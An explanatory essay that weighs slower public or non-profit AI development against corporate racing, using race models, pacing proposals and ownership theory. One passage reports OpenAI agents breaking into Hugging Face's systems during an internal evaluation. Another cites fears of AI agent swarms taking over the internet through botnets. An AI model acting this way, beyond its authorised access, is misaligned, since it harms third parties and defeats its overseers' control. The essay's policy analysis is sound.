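# Would slower AI research led by public or non-profit bodies do less harm, and is it worth the wait?

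## What is the argument for a slower public or non-profit developer?

*On the Need for an AI Public Option*, published in June 2023 on the blog Schneier on Security, argued that the United States government should develop its own AI models rather than leave the work to a few companies competing for profit. The security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders acknowledged that a public programme could mean lower quality and slower innovation, because it would face closer ethical scrutiny, more political constraints and no market competition. They still thought it worthwhile because it would give the public broader access to what they called "the most important technology of the 21st century".

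Their reasons were access and accountability, not human extinction. Schneier and Sanders expected people to trust AI assistants with every conversation and purchase, while the assistants quietly served the companies that owned them. They argued that a public programme would answer to elected politicians, and that small firms and non-profits could build on its models. Three years later, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposed turning both companies into government agencies if they fail in the financial markets, but dismissed the aim of replacing people with human-level AI as "fanciful".

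Others reach a similar conclusion because they fear a catastrophe. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, argue that private companies may never properly account for dangers that fall mostly on everyone else, so direct public control of general-purpose AI may eventually become necessary. They suggest that nations collaborate on a single project, much as European states jointly run the particle-physics laboratory CERN. Ideally, they write, there would be years of testing between one generation of AI and the next. They therefore see slowness as a benefit, rather than as a drawback worth accepting, as Schneier and Sanders do.

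Schneier and Sanders want a public option, a publicly funded model that people can use alongside commercial ones. *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, on Schneier on Security, describes this as a counterbalance to corporate AI, not a replacement for it. Such a model could widen access even if it were far less capable than the best models. It would do little to prevent a catastrophe, because companies would keep building more powerful systems, unless competition from the public model somehow made them more careful. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* objects that government cannot keep pace with technology companies. Someone who wants slower AI may not mind that, but the companies would not slow down just because the government fell behind.

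The idea of slower AI development outside the big companies predates the 2023 proposals. Google fired the researcher Timnit Gebru from its AI ethics team in 2020, and a year later she founded the non-profit Distributed AI Research Institute. IEEE Spectrum's *Timnit Gebru Is Building a Slow AI Movement* describes the project. The institute's first budget was $3.7 million from foundations, according to The Next Web's *Can Timnit Gebru's new lab challenge big tech's control over AI research?* (2021).

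### What developers build

A developer is an organisation that trains advanced AI models, whatever its legal form. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence would far exceed the best of them.

Training starts with pretraining, in which software adjusts the billions of numbers in a program called a neural network until the network predicts an enormous quantity of text and other data well. Further rounds teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. All this takes specialised chips, electricity, data and skilled people. In 2023 Schneier and Sanders put the computing cost of a single competitive training run at more than $100 million, about 27 times the whole first budget of Gebru's institute. The expense recurs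 because, as Schneier and Sanders point out, a frontier model loses much of its value within months, when a newer one appears. A small non-profit can study AI on a budget like the institute's, but it can't build a frontier model without a very rich backer.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he added that progress had been drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

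### Who owns a developer

| Type of developer | Who controls it | Who funds it | Who may take the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit company | Directors whom the shareholders elect | Investors, lenders and customers | Shareholders |
| Public benefit corporation | Directors, usually elected by shareholders, who must weigh a stated public purpose alongside returns | Investors, lenders and customers | Shareholders |
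| Non-profit | A board, which often chooses its own successors | Donors, grant-makers and sometimes customers | Nobody: the money stays in the organisation |
| Public agency | Officials who answer to a government or legislature | Mostly taxpayers | The state |
| International body | Member governments, usually through a joint council | Mostly member governments | Nobody privately: the members' agreement governs its use |

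A public benefit corporation belongs on the commercial side of this table, despite its name. Anthropic is one, and Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that investors were trading its shares on the stock market by the end of November 2026. Its directors have a legal reason to consider the public, but its shareholders still expect a return.

Non-profits have no shareholders, but they still depend on outside funding. In 2023, Schneier and Sanders doubted that a non-profit's founding intentions would survive market pressure, fickle donors and changes of leadership, and they cited OpenAI, which began as a non-profit. They prefer public bodies because voters can replace the people in charge. In *How to build AI for democracy*, an extract from their 2025 book, they concede that public bodies can also become corrupt.

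Owning shares in a developer is also different from running one. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders (not the Sanders who writes with Schneier) proposed that a US sovereign wealth fund take half the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, replied that the government would profit from the companies' growth and would be tempted to remove regulations that hindered it. Their example of public development is Apertus, a language model that Swiss public servants and university researchers built on public supercomputers.

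### What "slower" can mean

Slower research means that AI capabilities grow more slowly, for instance because a developer trains its next model later or doesn't use its newest model to help design a successor. Later deployment means that the developer builds the model on schedule and then withholds it from the public. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold back new capabilities. Government pressure has already held back some models. Anthropic suspended two for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 (Fortune, 2026).

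Withholding a model limits what customers and criminals can do with it, but accidents can happen before release. In July 2026, during an internal evaluation at OpenAI, the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that one of the models involved was unreleased. Delaying deployment would not have prevented the break-in.

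Pacing is deliberately slowing frontier progress without stopping it. In Amodei's version, companies keep training models but take long enough to make each one safe, and outside evaluators confirm that each one is. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement in 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The Decoder points out that they asked for the means to slow down, not for a stop or a pause.

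A pause halts training or deployment for a limited time. The Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit, called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000 signatories. Two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, have since proposed a permanent ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

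People who want to pace AI development and people who want to pause it disagree about the danger. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also runs a company that a pause would hurt. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable successors. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reckons that Amodei's offer amounts to slowing to 85 when the driver needs to stop. If he is right that nobody can tell where the edge is, a modest slowdown mainly delays the disaster. Pacing makes more sense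 if developers can see trouble coming and need time to deal with it.

### Ownership and speed can vary separately

An AI developer's speed doesn't depend only on whether it is a company or a public body. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a news article. That same autumn, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports.

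| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Google, with four Gemini 4 releases in about five weeks | Anthropic, with its six-week delay before pretraining |
| Not commercial | The US wartime atomic programme, which built the first nuclear reactor | Apertus, the Swiss public model, which trails the leading companies' models on performance benchmarks |

The atomic programme, though not an AI project, shows that a state can hurry. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, yet within four years he was overseeing the reactor that produced one. Fear of a German bomb drove the pace, as profit does elsewhere. The entries in the slow column also need qualifying. Anthropic is slow only compared with its own earlier plan, and Apertus lags even though nobody decided that it should.

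### Everyday harms and catastrophe

In 2023, Schneier and Sanders were concerned about harms including loss of privacy, underpaid technology workers, carbon emissions and the use of unlicensed data. These are everyday harms, as are fraud, lost jobs and damage to users' mental health. A catastrophe is an irreversible disaster, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over AI. Some harms fall between the two. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be worse than an everyday harm, but it would not be a catastrophe because people would recover.

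People can often learn from everyday harms. They notice the damage, sue, change the law and compensate at least some of the victims. Nobody can do any of this after extinction, so people who fear it want more testing beforehand.

How much one developer can achieve alone depends on the type of harm. The Swiss team behind Apertus used appropriately licensed data, which is a benefit regardless of what Google does. But the chance of catastrophe depends on every developer that can build a dangerous system, including the least careful one.

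### The five premises

The full argument, that a slower public or non-profit developer would do less harm and be worth the wait, rests on five premises.

1. Competition for profit makes AI development riskier. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the mechanism: a company that follows rigorous safety procedures moves more slowly, so it risks losing out to less scrupulous rivals, and even firms that would prefer caution end up hurrying. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has spoken of "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worries about a race to the bottom, Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports. Amodei agrees that this race is real, but he thinks competition can also raise standards, because talented recruits favour responsible employers and rival companies notice.

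2. A public or non-profit owner would behave differently. Without shareholders there is one less reason to rush. Carelessness, ambition and military rivalry would remain, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves cite Chernobyl, a state-run nuclear plant where a disaster happened without competitive pressure.

3. Extra time lowers harm. This holds only if people use the time well and there is something useful to do with it. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He now believes that an extra year or two, spent on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

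4. Rivals do not cancel the gain. Amodei says that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A developer that waited two years alone could therefore expect others to pass it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes industry leaders as caught in just this position: many see a need to slow down, and none can afford to do it alone.

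5. The harm avoided outweighs the benefits delayed. Waiting has victims too, if AI would have cured diseases sooner. Amodei's own father died of an illness that became curable a few years later.

People can accept some of these premises and reject others. Amodei wants more time but would leave companies to build the technology, so he doesn't need the claim about public owners. Schneier and Sanders do need that claim, but not the one about extra time, since they never offered slowness as a safety measure. Their case also holds if rivals move faster, because a public model that is less capable than the leading ones still gives people access to AI that voters control. Anyone who wants a slower public developer in order to prevent a catastrophe needs all five premises, and a rival that refuses to wait could undo the whole benefit they want.

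## Why do developers race, and could one cautious developer slow the rest?

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can explain why developers that would like to slow down keep racing, even if none of them is foolish or unusually greedy.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that several later ones extend. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to that team's level of safety, and otherwise causes a catastrophe. The losers' carelessness does no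 harm because they never finish their AI.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe.

Suppose two teams have enmity 1 and a maximum capability of 1, and neither knows how capable it is. Both begin with complete safety, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 per cent, a gain worth 0.01. But it also runs a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team makes the cut. The other team has the same reason to cut, and both go on cutting. Each further cut gains them less, since winning is worth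 less when the winner's AI is more likely to go wrong. At a safety level of 0.5, the gain has fallen to 0.005, the same as the loss, and neither team can do better by changing only its own safety level. In this situation, which economists call a Nash equilibrium, the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent.

Both teams end up worse off, each with a one-in-four chance of success instead of the one-in-two chance it would have had if both had kept complete safety.

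For n teams that know nobody's capability, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(en), or 1 if that comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Putting numbers into the three formulas gives these chances of catastrophe:

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
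|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Halving the enmity between teams lowers the risk, whatever the teams know. Doubling the maximum capability also lowers it, because skill then counts for more and skimping on precautions counts for less. Extra teams usually raise the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams skimp on precautions, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. With enmity 0.5 and a maximum capability of 6, the risk is about 0.5 per cent with five teams and about 2 per cent with two.

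### What rivals know about each other

In the table's first row, knowledge raises the risk from 50 to 67 per cent. A team that knows its own capability sets its safety level at half that figure, so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. When every team knows every capability, the strongest always wins, but to stay ahead it must keep its safety level no higher than its margin over the runner-up. With a margin of 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, which makes a catastrophe 90 per cent likely. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the teams would be safest if they knew nothing about any team's capability, including their own.

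That conclusion depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, kept most of the model but added luck. In their version, two states race to develop a dangerous military technology, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small advantage improves a state's chance of winning. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that discover they are level cut safety drastically to get ahead. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so in most races the danger is lower when both states know each other's capability than when each knows only its own.

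One historical example is the Manhattan Project, the US wartime atomic programme. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations. The government pressed on, partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

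A public developer would probably publish more about its progress than a company does. These results suggest that this openness would make companies more cautious if they were far behind or far ahead of it. But it could make companies that were level with it more reckless if they believed a small lead would decide the race.

### Why firms race for something they expect to regret

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in "doom" but delays its arrival. In the model, spreading a fixed pool of resources over more firms shifts more of it into speed, which raises the chance that AGI, once it arrives, proves disastrous.

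They also identify a critical number of firms below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. When more firms compete, they still race even though each can expect to lose from achieving it.

An invented example shows how racing can be rational. Suppose AGI has an even chance of going well or badly. If it goes well, the winner gains 100 and the others gain nothing. If it goes badly, every firm loses 200, including any that stayed out. The winner then has an expected loss of 50, and every other firm has an expected loss of 100. All of them would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that is sure somebody will build it would rather have the winner's smaller expected loss, so it joins. Dziuda gives the same reason in the University of Chicago public policy school's summary of the paper (UChicago Harris, 2026): a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well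 try to win.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with real options analysis, a method from finance for valuing the freedom to wait before investing. It uses "suicide region" for the conditions in which competition makes firms deploy as fast as they can despite an expected loss.

Executives who warn about AI while spending billions on it may be sincere. A firm caught in such a race can want rules that bind everyone, because they would remove the pressure to sacrifice safety. But the firm will keep racing until those rules are in place, so its sincerity doesn't make it safe to leave unregulated.

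In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Below it, more resources can make AGI safer, because a firm can afford to spend more on safety as well as on speed. Above it, they make AGI more dangerous. A government that subsidised every developer to make AI safer could therefore make it more dangerous if there were too many developers.

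### How strong the pressure is

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the pressure to race. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and capability research. Waiting helps because safety knowledge builds up each month and makes every later model less dangerous, but a developer that advances slowly also spends more months running systems that are already dangerous.

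In the main scenario, the three racing developers put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A single rule for all three, chosen to maximise their joint profits, would cut the share of computing power used for capability research to 0.06 per cent. The same progress would then take 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe. The rule would lower the risk this much even without accounting for losses to anyone outside the three companies.

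Gan explains the difference by the safety benefit a developer demands before accepting another month of delay. This benefit is measured as a reduction in cumulative hazard, which is the danger of each month added up over the whole period. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worth accepting if it lowers cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A racing developer requires 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 reflects ordinary impatience, since later profits are worth less. Another 0.5 comes from the developer counting only a third of the danger it adds and leaving the rest to its rivals. The remaining 7.5 is the value of a better chance at the commercial prize.

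In this model, a change of owner slows a developer only if the new owner cares less about coming first. A non-profit with no interest in the commercial prize, but otherwise no more public-spirited than a company, would accept the month's delay for 0.75 points instead of 8.3. A government agency that wanted to win for prestige or military advantage would be under much the same pressure as a company, because the formula doesn't depend on who receives the prize.

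Gan takes the 75 per cent from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then sets the strength of the contest so that the developers race at the assumed speed. The 7.5 therefore comes from fitting the model and isn't independent evidence that companies race for the prize. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, a racing developer demands 1.7 points, and a common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, although those cover all possible futures, not just a rapid takeoff.

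### Adding a cautious developer, or replacing a reckless one

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues report that "cautious public entry" can improve welfare "in some environments". UChicago Harris describes the idea as a government-sponsored project that puts safety ahead of speed. Such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and lead private competitors to behave more cautiously. A company might also slow its rivals if it could convince them that it was committed to moving slowly. Neither the abstract nor the summary specifies those environments, but other models give some idea of what the conditions might be.

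The effect of a cautious developer partly depends on whether it replaces a racing one or adds to the number of competitors. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss a team that refuses to cut corners, but we can work out the result from their model. Suppose one of the two teams in the example with a 50 per cent risk had an owner that insisted on complete safety. If the other team chooses a safety level of s, the cautious team wins only when it is more capable by at least 1 − s, which happens with probability s²/2. The racing team's expected payoff is therefore s(1 − s²/2), which is highest at a safety level of about 0.82, compared with the 0.5 it chose before. The racing team is now the favourite, so it has less need to cut corners and more to lose from a catastrophe. It wins two races in three, and the overall risk falls from 50 to 12 per cent.

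If the cautious team joins as a third and both racing teams remain, the two racers choose a safety level of about 0.48, slightly lower than before, and the cautious team wins fewer than 4 races in 100. The risk stays at about 50 per cent, whereas adding a third racer would raise it to 67 per cent. These figures assume enmity of 1. Companies that would be content to see a public project succeed would take fewer risks.

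Gan's results are consistent with this. When one of his three developers slows to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This reduction is 27 per cent of the one the common rule achieves. Most of it comes from the cautious developer's own restraint. The risk would still have fallen to about 61 per cent if its rivals had not reacted, because one of the three sources of danger had almost disappeared. The rivals' reaction accounts for only about 4 of the 18 percentage points. A new public developer alongside the existing three could reduce the risk only through its influence on them.

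One developer's restraint can also make the others speed up. Gan shows that after a small act of restraint by one of N developers, the others slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. Here Π is the commercial prize, and B is what each developer is worth after a safe outcome, whether or not it wins the prize. The threshold is 0 with two developers, so the rival always slows down, but it rises to 3 with three developers, 8 with four and 15 with five.

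When one developer holds back, its rivals' odds of winning improve, which affects them in two opposing ways. A developer with better odds of a large prize has more to lose in a catastrophe, so it becomes more careful. But a month's head start raises a developer's chance of winning more when that chance is near a half than when it is slim, so better odds can also give it a reason to hurry. The second effect is more likely to be the stronger one in a crowded field. Gan's main scenario has three developers and a Π/B of exactly 3, so a small act of restraint has no effect on rivals, and only a drastic one slows them.

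These findings support proposals to take over existing companies more than proposals to set up a new one. They also support mergers, whoever ends up in charge. In Gan's model, the risk is 53 per cent with two racing developers, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. If a government merged three companies into one public agency, much of the benefit would come from having fewer racers, and merging them into a private monopoly would have that same benefit. The models leave out how a monopoly might affect prices or democracy.

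UChicago Harris adds that Switzerland is "advancing a similar model" to the cautious government project. If that means Apertus, the comparison is generous, since companies have little reason to change their plans because of a system that cannot beat theirs.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if neither had. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that advocates of racing see AI development this way, and rejects that view. It argues that they overestimate what the winner gains, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, also criticizes this view. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called the hope of an international treaty on AI safety "fanciful".

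Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model the objection mathematically. In their model, two firms decide at every moment how fast to advance. Knowledge of safety improves at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger until the more advanced firm goes beyond what that knowledge can handle, at which point a catastrophe that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

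The table shows what one firm can expect to earn if both firms start level and choose once and for all between racing and keeping pace with safety. It uses numbers from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples: a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's, the discount rate is 3, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. The catastrophe rate is a constant 0.9 whenever a firm is ahead of safety.

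| | Rival keeps pace with safety | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps pace with safety | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| Firm races | 0.417 | 0.345 |

Racing earns a firm more whatever its rival does, yet both firms earn more when both hold back (0.400) than when both race (0.345). This is a prisoner's dilemma. But real firms don't choose just once; they watch each other and respond. If its rival would follow immediately, a firm that starts racing can expect to earn 0.345 instead of 0.417, which is less than the 0.400 it gets by holding back. Restraint can then last without a law or a treaty, because each firm knows it would earn less by breaking away.

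Whether firms keep racing depends on the rate of catastrophe. With these numbers, if the rate is below 0.5, a firm earns more by racing even if its rival responds by racing too, so lasting restraint is impossible. Between 0.5 and 1, both firms may hold back or both may race, and either outcome is stable, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1, endless racing is no longer stable, because a firm in the lead gains by slowing for a while even if its rival doesn't. Aschenbrenner's pessimism fits a rate below 0.5, and the critics' optimism is justified only if the rate is higher.

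Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms agree on how great the danger is, but in practice they may not. A company that thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely will see itself in the first case and race, however worried its competitors are.

In this model, a public developer that stays slow whatever happens gives its rival a reason to race. The rival's payoffs are then always those in the left-hand column of the table, where racing earns 0.417 and restraint earns 0.400. To hold others back in the model, a developer has to be ready to speed up if they do. Few supporters of slow public AI want such a developer, and it would need computing power and staff comparable to a leading company's.

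UChicago Harris says nearly the opposite, that a convincing commitment to caution makes rivals slow down. The results differ because the models assume different rewards. In a contest for one prize, a slow competitor makes the prize easier to win, so the others can slow down too. In Fudenberg and Koh's market, a firm's profits keep growing with its capability however far behind its competitor is, so a competitor's caution gives it no reason to slow down. Which model fits AI companies better depends partly on whether their customers settle on one supplier or keep paying more for every improvement.

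Firms are less likely to hold back when they can race in secret. Companies use their newest AI systems internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh extend their model so that a firm sees only what its rival has released. The longer a firm can race unseen, the closer its earnings come to 0.417 and the more tempting it is to cheat. If the danger is high enough, holding back is still worthwhile. If the danger is moderate, firms hold back only when a rival would soon see them racing. Armstrong and colleagues thought ignorance made a race safer, but the teams in their model choose only once, so they can't respond to each other.

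### Is it a race at all?

Most new technologies do not produce a single winner. Google was not the first search engine, and the development of electric power had no end point that one company could reach first. If leads in AI stay as short as they have been, a company that comes second will lose some revenue but won't be ruined.

In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe depends on how much arriving early matters. In his main scenario, a year's head start on two rivals raises a developer's chance of winning the prize from a third to 55 per cent. If arriving early matters half as much, developers put 8 per cent of their computing power into capability research instead of 50 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 per cent. If it matters twice as much, they put in 95 per cent and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 per cent.

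Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that the advantages of being first can lead firms to deploy prematurely, but that competition can also make a firm wait so that it can learn for free from a rival's experiments. Too few firms then enter the market. When firms wait for this reason, a public developer that moved first and published what went wrong would be more useful than a slow one.

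People who do call it a race can reply that AI might differ from search engines because it can help build its successor, so a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking. Nobody has yet turned such a lead into permanent dominance, but a company that sees even a modest chance of this has a reason to hurry.

The models also assume that safety slows a developer down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports this in part: a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. But some precautions also make a product more reliable, which makes up for the time they take. A company may also respond to better safety by going faster. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every developer devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the share for capability research rises from 50 to 75 per cent, leaving less for customers. The risk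 still falls, from 75 to 54 per cent. With a common rule on speed, the same share for safety would reduce the risk to 4 per cent.

Finally, the models assume that a catastrophe hits every developer equally. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out this assumption in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but *To regulate or not* (2019) makes the risk fall only on a developer that ignores safety. A careful developer can then outlast a careless one, so caution gives it an advantage that it wouldn't have in a shared catastrophe. Extinction is clearly a shared harm, but everyday harms often fall on customers or strangers, and a company may pay little for them unless a court makes it.

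*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that well-designed liability could deter reckless deployment even when the worst outcome is extinction. No court could award damages after extinction, but the paper reasons that smaller disasters have the same cause, AI systems that don't do what people intend. A company that takes care to avoid being sued over smaller disasters would therefore also make extinction less likely. Liability improves a company's incentives without a change of owner, but only if the company fears a lawsuit more than coming second.

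## In other industries, do public and non-profit owners cause less harm?

Lawsuits deter companies only from harms that someone can prove in court. The economic case for non-profit and public ownership is mostly about harms that victims can't prove or never notice. AI companies are too new to offer much evidence on whether different owners would cause fewer of these harms, but nursing homes, prisons and power plants have had several types of owner for decades.

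### When buyers cannot judge quality

In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that non-profits suit goods whose quality buyers can't judge. Parents who pay a nursery can't watch the staff all day, so an owner who keeps the profits can gain by hiring cheaper, less competent carers. The manager of a non-profit can't keep the surplus and so has less to gain from cheating.

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) turned this idea into a model in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*. An entrepreneur sells a service at an agreed price and only then decides how good to make it. Lower quality saves money, and the customer can't prove the difference in court. But poor quality also has non-financial drawbacks for the entrepreneur, such as a worse reputation or a guilty conscience. In a for-profit firm, the entrepreneur keeps the whole saving as cash. In a non-profit, the saving can only be spent on perks, such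 as nicer offices or longer holidays, which the entrepreneur values less than cash.

Suppose the manager of a nursing home could save $100,000 a year by employing fewer nurses, but would give up $70,000 to avoid the guilt and the bad reputation. If she owns the home and can keep the money, she cuts the nurses. If she runs a non-profit, she can take the saving only as perks. If she values a dollar of perks at 50 cents, the saving is worth $50,000 to her, so she keeps the nurses. Families who expect this will pay more for a place at a non-profit, so even a selfish entrepreneur may choose to found one.

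The argument depends on the $70,000, because a manager with no conscience or reputation to protect would cut the nurses in either case, since $50,000 of perquisites is better than nothing. The non-profit form only weakens the motive to cut, so the manager needs some other reason to maintain quality.

Glaeser and Shleifer also point out that non-profit status reassures customers only if the entrepreneur can't convert the firm to a for-profit after collecting their money. US law restricts what happens to the profits when a firm converts, although some abuses occur. The more profitable a firm is, the less attractive the non-profit form becomes to its founder, who wants only a limited amount of perks such as better offices and longer holidays. They conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a non-profit.

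According to SIOE, a society of economists who study institutions, a non-profit also has weaker reasons to control its costs, so non-profit ownership makes sense only where the gain in quality outweighs the resulting waste.

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the American Business Law Journal, disputes that non-profits are generally more trustworthy. It objects to comparing what a non-profit manager gains from cheating with what a for-profit manager gains. The nursing-home example gives one reason to be wary of that comparison, since each manager weighs her own gain against her own loss. The non-profit manager would also cut the nurses if she gained only $50,000 but stood to lose only $40,000, perhaps because no shareholder would dismiss her over a scandal.

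### When a contractor makes cuts that no contract forbids

Governments face a similar problem when they pay a company to run a public service. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, point out that no contract can cover everything that might happen, so it matters who decides what the contract leaves open. A private contractor that runs a prison can cut costs in any way the contract doesn't forbid, while a public manager has to ask the government first.

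In their model, a manager can put effort into reducing costs, which also harms quality, or into improving quality. In an invented example, with amounts in thousands of dollars, effort worth *e* cuts a prison's running costs by 20√*e*, and effort worth *i* makes the prison better by an amount worth 8√*i*. Each dollar saved does 80 cents' worth of damage, because the savings come from hiring fewer and less experienced guards.

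A private contractor keeps all the savings and bears none of the damage. He keeps cutting until another dollar of effort would save only a dollar, which happens at an effort of 100. This saves 200 but does 160 of damage, so society gains 40 before subtracting the effort. He has less reason to improve the prison, because the government pays for an improvement outside the contract only if the two sides agree on a new price. Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain equally, so the contractor puts in effort worth 4 and adds 16 to quality. After subtracting all the effort, the total is a loss of 48.

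A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change. The government takes the damage into account, so only 20 cents of each dollar saved are left to share. It could also replace her and carry out part of her idea without her. If that part is half, she bargains over the other half and gets a quarter of the whole gain, or 5 cents for each dollar saved. She saves only 10, does 8 of damage and adds 8 to quality. After subtracting her effort, worth 0.25 for the savings and 1 for quality, the net gain is 8.75.

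The result changes with the amount of damage and with the value of new ideas:

| | Private contractor | Public manager | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each dollar saved does 80 cents of damage | −48 | 8.75 | 20 |
| Each dollar saved does 20 cents of damage | 72 | 35 | 80 |
| 80 cents of damage, but effort on quality achieves five times as much | 240 | 176.75 | 404 |

With the numbers in the first two rows, the public manager does better when each dollar saved causes more than about 46 cents of damage. In the third row, the contractor does better because his incentive to improve quality is twice as strong as the manager's, and the improvements are worth far more than the damage from his cuts.

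Hart and colleagues conclude from this reasoning that private companies should collect rubbish, since a careless crew does little lasting damage. They conclude the same about making weapons, where new ideas matter a great deal and a contract can specify how the weapon must perform. They think the case for public ownership of prisons is reasonably strong, because no contract can specify exactly when a guard may use force.

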